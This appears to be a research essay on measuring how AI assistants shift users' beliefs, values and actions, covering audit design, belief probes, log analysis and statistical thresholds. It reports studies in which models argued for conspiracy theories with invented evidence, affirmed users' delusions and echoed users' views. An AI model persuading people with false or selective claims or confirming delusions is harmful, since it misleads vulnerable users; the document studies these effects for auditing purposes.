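Auditors could therefore measure each assistant's share of a person's conversations instead of sorting people into users and non-users. If people offered A had 75% of their conversations with A, and people offered B had 15% with A, the difference would again be 60 percentage points. Dividing 0.05 SD by 0.6 would give the effect of switching completely from B to A, but only if the effect rises in proportion to the share of conversations. It may not, since Ruth could ask Gemini for 50 recipes and Claude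 once about leaving her husband, and the conversation with Claude might matter more.

Some exposure to AI-written text will not appear in chatbot records. Gottfried and colleagues found that six in ten US adults read AI summaries in search results. A participant assigned to Claude may still read text written by Google's model every day.

### Updates during the study

Even people who use only their assigned assistant may not use the same model for six months. Metaxa and Engler (2026), in *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information*, point out that companies can retrain a model or change its hidden instructions without announcing it. In their monitoring project, models answer the same questions on hundreds of topics every week. In September 2025, the project recorded a rise in GPT-5's refusals on abortion that disappeared a week later. An audit with measurements only in January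 and July would have missed that change, and nobody can ask a past version a new question.

The random comparison remains valid after an update. The July result still estimates the effect of being offered A instead of B, including every update along the way. But it can't show which version caused the effect or whether the next version will have it. The 0.05 SD effect might have built up steadily, or it might have reached 0.10 SD by April and then halved after an update.

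A survey wave in April would help distinguish these cases. Auditors could also enrol half of the participants three months later, so that an April update reached one half midway through the study and the other half at the start. If the gap between A and B changed in both halves soon after the update, the update would be a likely cause, though news about the company at the same time could also explain the change.

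Keeping a record of each assistant's behaviour is cheaper than adding participants. Running Timoneda's abortion script 50 times for each of the six versions of the user takes 300 conversations. Doing this weekly for 26 weeks would take 7,800 conversations per assistant, slightly more than the entire original audit. Running it only 10 times per version each week would reduce the total to 1,560, which is enough to detect a large change but not a subtle one. The auditors would have to run the script in the same app that participants use.

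Researchers could avoid updates by giving participants a fixed model through a custom app. The treatment would stay the same, but it would gradually become less like the product other people were using.

### Trials under way and proposed

The closest field trial to this design is a registered experiment in Latin America, *Estimating the Political Impacts of Artificial Intelligence* (Cao, 2026). It gives people different AI tools and tracks their attitudes, opinions and beliefs for several weeks. The intervention began in July 2025 and is due to end in December 2026.

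*Does AI Use Make People More Conservative or More Progressive?* proposes a six-month trial and reports no results. The trial would randomly assign 600 to 900 people to an ordinary assistant, the same assistant with instructions to present several perspectives, or no access to that assistant. The two assistants would differ only in their instructions, so the trial would not compare brands. The proposal acknowledges that some people may not use their assigned assistant and that the group without access may use others.

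With 200 to 300 people in each of the equal-sized groups, and the same correlation of 0.7 between first and last answers, the trial would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.16 to 0.20 SD between any two groups. It would probably miss a difference of 0.05 SD.

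## Belief probes and conversation logs

General attitude scales can miss a change in a single belief. If an assistant convinced Ruth, the nurse, that her hospital was going to close, she might leave her job even if her answers to twenty questions about politics and public services stayed the same. Auditors can track one belief with a belief probe, a fixed statement that people rate repeatedly over time. If Ruth shares her conversation logs, auditors can also read what the assistant told her about the hospital.

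### Writing the statement

Suppose Ruth rates the statement "My hospital will close within five years" from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true) in January and again in July. The five-year period ends six months later in the July survey, so her rating could change even if her expectations have not. The wording "My hospital will close before the end of 2030" avoids this problem because the deadline is the same in every wave.

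Each statement should also make only one claim. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 3,996 US adults to rate a conspiracy theory before and after discussing it with an AI. One participant's theory was that the government spreads chemtrails (chemicals supposedly released by aircraft) to control behaviour. Someone who came to believe in the spraying but thought it was meant to change the weather would struggle to rate that statement. Auditors could use one statement about the spraying and another about its purpose.

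Participants each chose a conspiracy theory and described it in their own words, and a language model condensed each description into one sentence for them to rate. A few sentences stated the official account instead of the conspiracy, so a high rating meant disbelief in the theory and the researchers had to reverse those scores. Auditors who let a model write personal probes should check that each probe states the belief being measured before anyone answers.

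Personal probes suit experiments where the researchers choose the topic of conversation. In everyday use, nobody knows in January what Ruth will ask about over the next six months, so auditors need a bank of statements on topics that many people raise, such as their job, health, money and family.

The slider used by Costello and colleagues combined belief and confidence, because its midpoint meant "uncertain". Someone might choose 50 after weighing good evidence on both sides, or because she has never thought about the matter. Asking how sure she is of her rating separates the two:

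| | Hospital will close before the end of 2030 | How sure she is of that rating |
|---|---|---|
| January | 50 | 20 |
| July | 50 | 80 |

Using both ratings, auditors can see that Ruth had no real opinion in January and has a firm one in July. With only the first, they would conclude that nothing had happened. But the extra question gives people more to think about, which adds to survey reactivity.

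### When to ask

Costello and colleagues took the second rating right after the conversation, which typically lasted 5 to 10 minutes. That timing suits a test of persuasion but not of drift, because much of such a shift can fade within a month, as follow-ups to the election experiments showed. Auditors should send probes outside the app, on dates unrelated to when people use the assistant.

Even then, someone who uses an assistant every day will always answer within a day or so of a conversation. Asking her to stop for two weeks beforehand would cause the disruption described earlier for withdrawal trials. It is easier to check the logs for when she last discussed the subject. If Ruth last discussed the hospital in May and rates the statement in July, two months have passed since the assistant could have influenced her on that subject, even if she asked it for a recipe that morning.

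### Off-topic items

An off-topic item is a question about something the assistant never discussed with the person. It helps auditors detect changes the assistant didn't cause. For Ruth, the question could be whether the city will build a new stadium before the end of 2030. It should be similar to the main probe in how uncertain people are about it and how often it appears in the news. Otherwise, answers to the two could change differently for reasons unrelated to the assistant.

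Auditors can't simply compare the topics Ruth discussed with those she didn't. She probably asked about the hospital because something had already made her worry about it. One solution is to assign topics at random, giving each participant ten topics from a bank of forty to discuss with the assistant. The holdout group gets a random ten as well but doesn't discuss them with an assistant. In this invented example, the figures are average changes over six months:

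| Statements | Users | Holdout group | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| On assigned topics | +9 | +3 | 6 |
| On other topics | +4 | +3 | 1 |

The 1-point difference on the other topics has two possible explanations. If users have started giving higher ratings to everything, or if different kinds of people dropped out of the two groups, that point is an error that probably affects the assigned topics too. The effect of discussing a topic is then 6 − 1 = 5 points. But if a change in belief about one topic has spread to others, the 1 point is part of the assistant's effect, and subtracting it would underestimate that effect.

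In an exploratory analysis, Costello and colleagues found that when the AI argued for one conspiracy theory, belief in others it had not mentioned also rose, and that belief in them fell when it argued against one. An auditor who used a second conspiracy theory as the off-topic item would therefore underestimate the effect, so a statement about the stadium would be safer.

### Beliefs that moved both ways in one session

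Costello and colleagues wanted people who were unsure, so they kept only those who first rated their theory between 25 and 75. They randomly assigned each person to an AI that argued either for or against the theory. Except in the third experiment, they also told the models that inventing evidence was allowed.

| Model | Change when the AI argued for the theory | Change when it argued against |
|---|---|---|
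| GPT-4o with its safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| Standard GPT-4o | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Standard GPT-4o, told to use only accurate claims | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |

GPT-5.2 was the exception. When the researchers told it to argue for a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations, and average belief in it fell by 14.0 points.

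The paper gives the first rise, of 13.6 points, as 1.19 SD. This is much larger than the effects in earlier sections, partly because the study excluded everyone whose starting rating was below 25 or above 75, which reduced the SD of the starting ratings to about 11.4 points. If the SD were 25 to 30 points, as I assumed for the UK political ratings, the same rise would be 0.45 to 0.54 SD. Auditors who select people by their starting belief should divide by the SD of the whole population or report the shift in points.

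The experiments had no control group that talked to the AI about something else. Costello and colleagues left it out because earlier studies of this kind had found almost no change in such groups. Random assignment still allows a fair comparison between people whose belief the AI tried to raise and people whose belief it tried to lower, a difference of 13.6 + 12.1 = 25.7 points in the first experiment. But that comparison can't show that the AI was about equally good at raising and lowering belief. If thinking about a theory for longer had by itself raised everyone's rating by 2 points, the AI would have raised belief by 11.6 points and lowered it by 14.1.

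Similar average changes also hid different patterns. In the first experiment, 16% of people who heard arguments against their theory moved at least 40 points in the direction argued, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. The AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some truth to it, and persuaded a smaller number more completely that it was false. Auditors should therefore report the share of people who moved by more than some large amount and compare it with the share in a comparison group.

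Afterwards, everyone who had heard arguments for a conspiracy learned from the researchers that the AI might have used false information. These participants then had a second conversation, in which GPT-4o rebutted the false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it had started. The chemtrails participant's belief rose from 49 to 99 and then fell to 10.

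This shows that a belief an AI has just strengthened is easy to weaken again, at least when people learn that they have been misled. It is less informative about a belief that someone has held for six months and perhaps repeated to friends. The last rating came straight after the correction, so nobody knows whether the correction lasted. Correcting a false belief also changes the belief that auditors are measuring. They may have to correct dangerous beliefs at once, and should then exclude later ratings of those statements from the estimate of drift.

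People who said they trusted AI moved further in either direction, while frequent users of AI moved less. The researchers did not randomly assign trust or past use, so something other than experience may explain why frequent users moved less. Still, auditors who recruit people with little experience of AI could overestimate how much the same arguments would move regular users.

### Two weeks later, with 47 people

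*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* reports an experiment with a longer gap between ratings. The researchers recruited 54 young adults at the University of Hong Kong, analysed data from 53, and questioned 47 of them again after 14 to 16 days. Participants used a 9-point scale to rate the immorality of events such as a manager promoting a relative who performs badly. They discussed four of these events with a chatbot instructed to change their rating, and four with a chatbot that kept to non-moral matters.

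The second set works much like off-topic items. The same people rated those events at the same times, but nobody argued with them about right and wrong. The researchers scored each change as a proportion of the starting rating:

| | Persuasive chatbot | Neutral chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight after the conversation | 0.087 | −0.020 | 0.107 |
| Two weeks later | 0.158 | 0.030 | 0.128 |

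The later difference was barely significant (p = 0.043) after the researchers removed two outliers. The reported test statistic implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.004 to 0.25, so the lasting effect could be anywhere from almost nothing to twice the estimate. If the estimate is right, a new study would need about 84 people at follow-up for an 80% chance of detecting the effect.

Ratings straight after the conversation and at follow-up did not differ significantly in either direction, so the data don't establish the claim in the paper's abstract that the effect grew stronger over the two weeks.

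A more serious problem is how the chatbot chose its side. If someone's first rating was above 5, it argued for leniency, and if it was below 5, it argued for strictness. Regression to the mean also lowers high ratings and raises low ones. Suppose ratings average about 6 and have a reliability of 0.7, like the typical value item in the General Social Survey. Regression alone would then produce these changes:

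| Direction of argument | First rating | Expected change from regression | Change after conversation | Change after two weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | −0.44 | −0.50 | −0.67 |
| Stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | +0.84 | +1.25 | +1.48 |

My calculation probably exaggerates the problem. Some events really are worse than others, so a high rating may reflect a person's settled view rather than chance. People who rate an event twice in one session may also remember their first answer. The researchers report that additional analyses ruled out regression to the mean. But the average rating of the neutral events cannot rule it out, because it combines high and low ratings, which would move in opposite directions and cancel out. Choosing the direction of the argument at random, as Costello and colleagues did, would have avoided the problem.

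I would therefore treat the study as decent evidence that a chatbot can change moral judgments within a session, which fits the much larger persuasion experiments. It also gives a reason to test whether the change lasts, though the study is too small to show how much of it does. The participants were about 23 on average, and the chatbot had instructions to change their minds, so the result doesn't show how ordinary advice would affect Ruth.

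Participants also rated how severely each offender should be punished. The chatbot had a small overall effect on these ratings, but that effect was gone two weeks later. People who had changed their minds about how wrong an act was had not consistently changed how severely they wanted the offender punished.

### Actions that a belief probe misses

In *Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) measured attitudes and actions in the same people. In two preregistered experiments with 14,779 UK adults, an AI tried to persuade participants to support one of eight real petitions, on matters such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. The comparison group talked to an AI about a neutral topic. To sign, participants had to enter their name and email address on a separate website, and the researchers counted only people who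 completed every step.

In the first experiment, persuasion raised the share of participants who signed the petition by 12.8 percentage points. Participants also gave about 8 pence more of a bonus payment to the organisation behind the petition. In the second experiment, the share who signed rose by 19.7 points, while support for the petition rose by only 0.15 SD.

The approaches that changed attitudes most did not produce the most signatures. In the first experiment, the correlation between the effect on support and the effect on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In the second, it was 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies. These correlations are imprecise because there are so few points. The 95% confidence interval for the first runs from about −0.5 to 0.5, so a moderate relationship is still possible.

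The difference is clearer in the results for individual strategies. In the first experiment, instructions to give information about the issue raised support by 0.20 SD, compared with 0.07 SD for other instructions, but both raised signing by about the same amount (12 and 13 points). In the second, informing people was among the best strategies for changing attitudes and the worst for getting signatures.

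In exploratory analyses, Hackenburg and colleagues found that attitudes changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while signing increased mainly among those who already had. Ruth could likewise act differently without changing her attitude. If she rates "I would like the senior post" at 85 in both January and July, a probe shows no drift, even if the assistant is the reason she finally applied. Auditors should therefore also record dated actions, such as applying for a job, moving house or ending a relationship. Signing a petition takes a minute or two, so the experiments don't show how often an assistant would prompt someone to make decisions this large.

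Beliefs can also change without a clear change in behaviour. In their last experiment, Costello and colleagues asked participants to write a social media post about their theory and say how likely they would be to share it. Claude and Grok had raised belief by more than 20 points, but the share of people willing to post in favour of the theory rose by only about 9 points with each model, and neither rise was quite statistically significant. When the models argued against a theory, that share fell by 24 points. Participants may be more careful about what they tell others than about what they privately believe. The posts were hypothetical, so the gap might be different for real ones.

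In *Macroeconomic Expectations and Credit Card Spending*, Galashin, Kanz and Perez-Truglia (2020) found a similar gap in an experiment without AI. They gave randomly chosen bank customers expert forecasts of inflation and the exchange rate. Among the 2,872 participants, the forecasts changed expectations but not spending. An auditor who saw only the changed expectations might have wrongly predicted a change in spending.

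An assistant could do the reverse, leaving an expectation alone while changing what people do about it. Suppose users and the holdout group both rate the chance of their hospital closing at 60 on average, in January and in July. The assistant doesn't dispute the risk, but it advises anyone who is worried to start applying elsewhere. These invented figures show how many people applied for another job by July, grouped by their January rating:

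| January rating | Holdout group | Users |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 10% | 10% |
| 80 | 18% | 34% |

A belief rating 40 points higher is associated with 8 more applicants per 100 people in the holdout group and 24 more among users. Auditors who compared only the July ratings would find no difference between the groups. Grouping people by their January rating keeps the comparison fair because the assistant could not yet have affected that rating.

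### What 1.5 million conversations contain

A company can study conversation logs on a far larger scale than belief probes, which require people to answer questions. Sharma and colleagues, whose analysis of user ratings I described earlier, also examined a random sample of about 1.5 million Claude conversations from 12 to 19 December 2025. One Claude model removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical ones, and a more capable one rated the rest. To protect privacy, the researchers studied automated summaries of groups of conversations instead of reading individual ones.

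They looked for three ways in which a conversation could lead someone astray, and rated each as absent, mild, moderate or severe:

| Category | What could happen | What counts as severe |
|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The user comes to believe something false | The AI confirms a delusion or supplies invented information |
| Value judgment distortion | The AI's values replace the user's | The user systematically hands moral judgments to the AI |
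| Action distortion | The user acts against their own values | The user hands over many decisions in different parts of life |

Severe reality distortion potential was the most common of the three, at 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. The other two each appeared in more than 1 in 10,000 conversations. Sharma and colleagues also recorded four circumstances that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional attachment to it, dependence on it, and vulnerability. About 1 conversation in 300 showed signs of severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis.

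The rates depended heavily on the subject. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for one of the three distortions, compared with under 1% of those about software, which made up about 40% of use. An auditor with a limited budget should therefore write more probes about relationships and health than about software.

Reality distortion most often happened when the AI agreed with what the user already thought. The next most common cause was false precision, where the AI gave exact answers to questions nobody could answer exactly. The AI invented facts less often. The beliefs at risk were most often about what another person was thinking or feeling. If Ruth describes an argument and the assistant declares her husband a narcissist, a fact-checker has no source to check the claim against. A probe such as "My husband wants my career to succeed"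 could still detect a change in her opinion of him.

### How accurate are the rates?

Sharma and colleagues compared the classifier with human raters and found that more than 95% of its ratings were within one level of the human rating. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a classifier that rated every conversation mild would be within one level unless the human rating was severe.

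When an event is rare, even a low false positive rate can greatly inflate its measured frequency. A rate of 0.076% is about 1,140 conversations out of 1.5 million. If the classifier wrongly labelled just 1 harmless conversation in 2,000 as severe, about 750 of the 1,140 would be false positives. The first model's screening caused the opposite error, since it kept almost 90% of the relevant conversations and missed the rest. The paper's confidence intervals account for sampling variation, but not for either type of error.

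The rates also count conversations instead of people. Suppose someone has 1,000 conversations in six months. If severe reality distortion potential were equally likely in every conversation, the chance of encountering it at least once would be:

1 − (1 − 0.00076)¹⁰⁰⁰ = 0.53

More than half of such users would be affected. But if a few people in crisis accounted for nearly all these conversations, almost no one else would be affected. The researchers could not tell these cases apart because privacy restrictions limited them to single conversations. The difference matters for an audit of drift because a belief is more likely to last if someone returns to it every night for a month than if she mentions it once.

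### From a transcript to a belief

Sharma and colleagues call what they measured "potential" because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user. In one group of conversations, people suspected that colleagues, relatives or government agencies were following them. They asked whether they were crazy, and the AI affirmed their suspicions with words such as "CONFIRMED". The same transcript could come from a user who rated the suspicion at 40 out of 100 before the conversation and 90 afterwards, one who rated it at 95 both times, or one who rated it at 90 that night and 40 the next morning.

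The researchers looked for signs that users' beliefs, values or actions had actually been distorted, such as regret at sending a message the AI had written, or actions based on a false belief. They found signs of distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%. They found no signs of distorted values, but a transcript seldom shows what someone's values were before, so the transcripts may have contained nothing for the classifier to detect.

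Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably too low, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so. That is plausible, but other errors could inflate the figures. A person who acts on a conspiracy theory after the AI agreed with it may have believed it for years and might have acted anyway.

Costello and colleagues had another AI system check the accuracy of the assistant's claims in their first three experiments. Arguing for a conspiracy raised belief in it by 5 to 12 points even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims. The models could mislead by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out the context, so an auditor who searched the logs only for false statements would have passed many of these conversations as harmless.

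Logs and probes are more useful together, provided auditors don't choose which users to compare based on what happened in their conversations. If 500 users discussed their failing marriages and think worse of their partners in July, the marriages may have caused both the conversations and the lower opinions, like the life events described earlier.

A company could make a fairer comparison by starting from the first mention of the subject, as in the log analysis suggested for the hidden persuasion experiment. When a user first mentions trouble with a partner, the company would randomly assign her to the ordinary assistant or to a version that avoids judging people who aren't present. Weeks later, it would send both groups the same probes, including off-topic ones, mixed in with questions on other matters. It would need users' consent in advance, without revealing which subject triggers the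 assignment.

At the rates found in the Claude study, the company would need about 40,000 relationship conversations to find 3,200 with at least moderate potential for distortion. It would need about 4.2 million conversations on all subjects to find 3,200 with severe reality distortion potential, and it could not ethically let an assistant keep confirming delusions to half of the users in those 3,200. An experiment can therefore measure the common, milder kinds of influence much more easily than the rare ones that worry people most.

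## How large a shift should count as concerning

Once auditors have an estimate, such as the 2-point shift on career importance in the invented trial, they still have to decide whether to act on it. They need to know whether the shift is detectable, large and objectionable, and it can meet some of these criteria but not others.

Whether a study detects a shift depends heavily on the number of participants. The confidence interval around the same 2-point effect included zero with 100 people in each group, but not with 1,600. Whether a shift is large depends on what it changes in people's lives or in society, and whether it is objectionable depends on how it came about. Few people would object to a 20-point rise in how much Ruth values her career if it happened because the assistant told her, correctly, that senior nurses can choose their shifts. But many would object to a 2-point rise if a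 recruitment agency had secretly paid the assistant's owner to talk nurses into moving.

### Choosing the smallest effect of interest

The smallest effect of interest is the smallest shift the auditors would act on. They should set it before seeing the data, because otherwise a company could see an effect of 0.15 SD and then decide that concern begins at 0.20 SD.

In *Tailored to you*, a five-day trial of personalised chatbots, the Google DeepMind researchers set the threshold at 0.30 SD, or 6 points on Ruth's scale. They ran 5,000 simulations and planned for 380 people per arm, to give at least a 90% chance of detecting a difference that large after correcting for multiple tests. The threshold therefore seems to reflect what the trial could reliably detect more than how much change would matter to people. Both differences in the three-week sycophancy trial were about 0.2 SD, so a company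 that acted only on effects of 0.30 SD or more would have ignored them.

*Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017), a guide for psychologists, recommends basing the threshold on the available sample when researchers have no theoretical or practical reason to choose another. In an audit, this would give smaller trials more lenient thresholds. With 100 people in each arm, the method gives a threshold of 0.41 SD, or about 8 points on Ruth's scale, which is more than people moved after one openly persuasive conversation. Lakens thinks such a wide threshold will at least make it obvious that a study can rule out only very large effects. But a company auditing its own product would have a reason to run a small trial, so someone else should set the threshold.

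Researchers can also set the threshold by convention. *Changes in social norms during the early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, which compared two survey waves in 43 countries, used 0.10 SD because its researchers found no substantive basis for another figure.

Medical researchers sometimes ask patients how large a change has to be to matter. According to *Making 'null effects' informative*, people with lower back pain begin to say they feel "slightly better" when their pain rating falls by 9 mm on a 100 mm scale, so 9 mm counts as the smallest difference that matters. Asking people works less well for values, because they may not notice that their values have changed, or may judge the change by their new standards. Auditors could instead show pairs of completed questionnaires to people outside the trial and ask whether the two respondents would make different decisions.

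Auditors can also translate the shift into behaviour. Suppose that for every 10 points higher nurses rate their careers, 2 more in every 100 move to another city for work within a year. A shift of 2 points would then mean 4 more moves per 1,000 nurses. This assumes that changing the rating changes the behaviour, which the petition experiments give some reason to doubt.

Whichever method they use, auditors should also state the threshold in points on the original scale, because studies define the SD differently. For the daily closeness ratings in *Tailored to you*, a shift of 0.30 SD by the paper's definition is about 0.24 points. The same shift is only 0.14 SD when measured against the spread among people.

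### Testing for the absence of a meaningful effect

In the audit of 160 ChatGPT users before the 2026 midterms, turning memory on shifted answers 0.10 SD toward the user's party (p < 0.05). CITP Blog's *After the election, ChatGPT will (sometimes) tell you who you should have* (2026) reports a repeat with 167 users, in which the shift was 0.08 SD and no longer significant (p = 0.07). The second result implies a 95% confidence interval from about −0.01 to 0.17 SD, with the earlier estimate well inside it, so the loss of significance does not show that ChatGPT had stopped shifting its answers toward users' parties.

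Researchers often mistake a non-significant result for evidence of no effect. Lakens found the words "no effect" in 108 articles in one psychology journal, and most of those conclusions rested on a non-significant result. No test can show that an effect is exactly zero, but an equivalence test can show that it is probably smaller than the smallest effect of interest.

The DeepMind trial provides an example. People whose chatbot had a summary of their questionnaire reported 0.14 points more regret about what they had shared or decided than the control arm. That difference was 0.13 SD, with a standard error of about 0.084 SD, and it was not significant. To test whether it is practically zero, auditors first set bounds at −0.30 and +0.30 SD. They then calculate how many standard errors the estimate lies from each bound:

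distance from the lower bound = (0.13 + 0.30) ÷ 0.084 = 5.1

distance from the upper bound = (0.30 − 0.13) ÷ 0.084 = 2.0

The estimate lies inside both bounds by more than 1.64 standard errors, the cutoff for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the data rule out an effect of 0.30 SD or more in either direction. The auditors would reach the same answer by checking that the 90% confidence interval, from −0.01 to 0.27, falls inside the bounds. They use 90% because each of the two tests allows a 5% error.

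With bounds of ±0.20 SD, the estimate would be only 0.8 standard errors from the upper bound, and the test would fail. This would mean that the trial was too small to rule out an effect above 0.20 SD, not that the effect is that large. By the same method, and under the earlier assumptions about Kalla's trial, the hidden arguments' effect of 0.034 SD is practically zero with bounds of ±0.10 SD, but the result is inconclusive with bounds of ±0.05 SD.

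An equivalence test and an ordinary significance test together can give four results. In these invented examples, the smallest effect of interest is 2 points:

| Estimate | 90% interval | 95% interval | What the auditors can say |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 | −1.1 to 1.7 | Any effect is too small to act on |
| 1.0 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 0.4 to 1.6 | There is an effect, but it is too small to act on |
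| 3.0 | 1.8 to 4.2 | 1.6 to 4.4 | There is an effect, and it may be large enough to act on |
| 1.5 | −0.5 to 3.5 | −0.9 to 3.9 | The trial cannot settle the matter |

Even the estimate of 3.0 doesn't firmly establish an effect of at least 2 points, because both intervals extend below 2. Auditors who want that assurance need an interval entirely above the threshold.

### How many people an audit needs

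The standard error of a difference between two equal arms, in SD units, is √(2 ÷ *n*), where *n* is the number of people in each arm. To have an 80% chance of a significant result at the 5% level, the true difference *d* must be 2.8 standard errors (1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80% chance). Solving for *n* gives:

*n* = 2 × 2.8² ÷ *d*² = 15.7 ÷ *d*²

Halving the difference to be detected quadruples the number of people needed. An equivalence test needs slightly more people, about 17.1 ÷ *d*², if the true effect is zero.

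Adjusting for January answers, as described earlier, roughly halves these numbers if January and July answers correlate at 0.7:

| Difference | To detect it, per arm | With January answers | To rule it out, per arm | With January answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 SD | 175 | 89 | 191 | 97 |
| 0.10 SD | 1,570 | 800 | 1,713 | 870 |
| 0.034 SD | 13,600 | 6,900 | 14,800 | 7,600 |

The DeepMind researchers planned for 380 people per arm instead of 175 because they wanted a 90% chance of detecting an effect and corrected for many tests. Auditors also have to recruit extra people to allow for dropout.

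The sample sizes for ruling out an effect are too low if the assistant has a small real effect. If the true effect is 0.05 SD, ruling out 0.10 SD takes about 4,900 people per arm without January answers, nearly three times as many as when the true effect is zero. An audit that could reassure the public about effects of 0.10 SD is therefore feasible for a large company or a government, but probably not for a typical university team.

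### What an average can hide

These calculations all concern average shifts. Opposite shifts can cancel in an average, as in the tariff example, and people can also become more alike without changing the average. Suppose half of a group of nurses rate their careers at 70 and half at 30. After a year of similar advice, the first half rate them at 60 and the second half at 40. The average is still 50, but the SD has halved from 20 to 10. Auditors should compare the spread of answers in each arm as well as the average.

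A small average can also come from a few people who changed greatly. If changes follow a bell curve, with the 15.5-point SD from noise calculated earlier for Ruth's scale, two assistants with the same average effect produce different numbers of large rises:

| | Average rise | People who rise by at least 30 points |
|---|---|---|
| No assistant | 0 | 26 per 1,000 |
| Assistant moves everyone by 2 points | 2 | 35 per 1,000 |
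| Assistant moves one user in ten by 20 points | 2 | 50 per 1,000 |

With about 1,100 people in each arm, auditors would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between 26 and 50. They still couldn't tell which of the 50 had changed because of the assistant, so a threshold for one person has to be set differently.

A shift too small for any individual to notice can matter to society if it moves many people in the same direction. If opinions follow a bell curve, an average shift of 0.10 SD moves about 4 in 100 people across the midpoint. Suppose 40% of 50 million voters use an assistant that moves 1 in 100 of its users from opposing a proposal to supporting it. That is 200,000 voters, or 0.4% of the electorate, enough to turn a 49.7% to 50.3% defeat into a narrow win. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (2026) similarly argues that small nudges, such as selective facts and built-in assumptions,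 can compound into significant influence.

The threshold should depend on how many people use the assistant. An average effect of 0.05 standard deviations on political views would hardly matter in an app with 1,000 users, but could decide a close vote if the app had 20 million. The threshold should also depend on whether rival assistants shift views in the same direction, because opposite effects would partly cancel across the population.

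### DeliberationBench: comparison with public deliberation

Cosmos Institute's *AI is changing our minds. When is that a good thing?*, which makes the case for DeliberationBench, rejects the simplest rule, that an assistant should leave its users' views unchanged. Its reason is that people often change their views after learning accurate information. Rewarding a model for keeping views the same might also lead it to prevent changes that users want.

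*DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) proposes comparing an assistant's influence with that of a deliberative poll. Organisers of such a poll ask a random, representative sample of citizens about some policies. The participants then read balanced briefing materials, discuss the policies in small groups and question competing experts before answering the original questions again. People can accept this comparison if they agree that deliberation is a fair way to change opinions, even if they disagree about which opinions are right.

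The researchers took 65 proposals on 12 topics from four US deliberative polls held between 2019 and 2023. They recruited 4,088 US adults and randomly assigned each to a topic and to one of six models: GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 4, Llama 4 Scout or DeepSeek V3.1. Three quarters of participants discussed their topic with the model, which had no instruction to persuade them. The remaining quarter, the control group, talked to it about travel. Six of the topics concerned chatbots, so the researchers needed to check that just using a chatbot did not change people's views on those topics.

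After talking for an average of ten minutes, 44% of those who had discussed their topic said the conversation had changed their views. Individual answers moved by an average of 0.94 points on a scale from 0 to 10 for political proposals and 1.30 points for proposals about chatbots. These averages ignore the direction of each shift, so part of them is noise.

The average shifts on individual proposals were associated with the shifts in the deliberative polls, for both politics (p = 0.02) and chatbots (p = 0.01). The control arm had no significant association (p = 0.46 and 0.26). Hewitt and colleagues conclude that discussing the topic caused the similarity. That is plausible, but a significant result in one arm and a non-significant one in the other does not show that the arms differ. The control arm had about a third as many people, so its averages had standard errors about 1.7 times as large.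 A direct test of the difference between the two associations would be more convincing.

The deliberative polls reduced the standard deviation of participants' answers by 0.13 points, but it rose after conversations with an AI, by 0.11 for politics and 0.10 for chatbots. The polls also narrowed the gap between Democrats and Republicans by 0.31 points, while the AI conversations left it about the same (+0.03). Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told people what they wanted to hear, but they didn't test this. The increase in spread also didn't differ significantly from the change in the control arm (p = 0.07).

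The six models did not differ significantly in their effects. If their effects really are similar, users of rival assistants would shift in the same direction, and competition between companies would do little to cancel a collective shift.

### Does matching deliberation make influence acceptable?

An association between two sets of shifts is a weak test of whether the assistant influenced people as deliberation did. In this invented example, both assistants' shifts correlate perfectly with those from deliberation:

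| Proposal | Deliberation | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wealth tax | +0.2 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Ranked-choice voting | +0.4 | +2.0 | −0.3 |
| New nuclear plants | +0.6 | +3.0 | −0.1 |

Assistant A moved people five times as far as deliberation did, and assistant B moved them the opposite way on every proposal. So auditors should also compare the size and direction of the shift on each proposal.

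Even if two shifts match closely in size and direction, people may have changed their minds for different reasons. One person may come to support a wealth tax after hearing strong arguments from both sides, and another because a fluent chatbot presented only one side. Hewitt and colleagues accept that the mechanisms may differ and don't want companies to train models to score well on the benchmark.

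Deliberation can also be wrong. The organisers choose the experts and write the briefing materials, and an assistant could give people relevant facts that the organisers left out, in which case a divergence from the poll would be an improvement. The polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers excluded immigration. All the data come from the United States. Hewitt and colleagues recommend investigating any large divergence individually, especially one that benefits the company that made the model.

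The most serious limit of using deliberative polls in a drift audit is that they cover public policy, where citizens have to live with a common decision. There is no such poll on whether Ruth should put her career before her marriage, and if there were, she would have little reason to follow the average citizen.

### Accuracy

Auditors could instead object only when an assistant changes people's beliefs with false information. They can check many factual claims without judging anyone's politics, and persuasion and accuracy can conflict. The Star's *AI is getting dangerously good at political persuasion* (2025) reports that in British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, prompting a GPT-4 model to overwhelm people with information reduced its accuracy from 78% to 62%. The shifts in opinion that followed are easier to criticise than shifts of the same size based on true claims.

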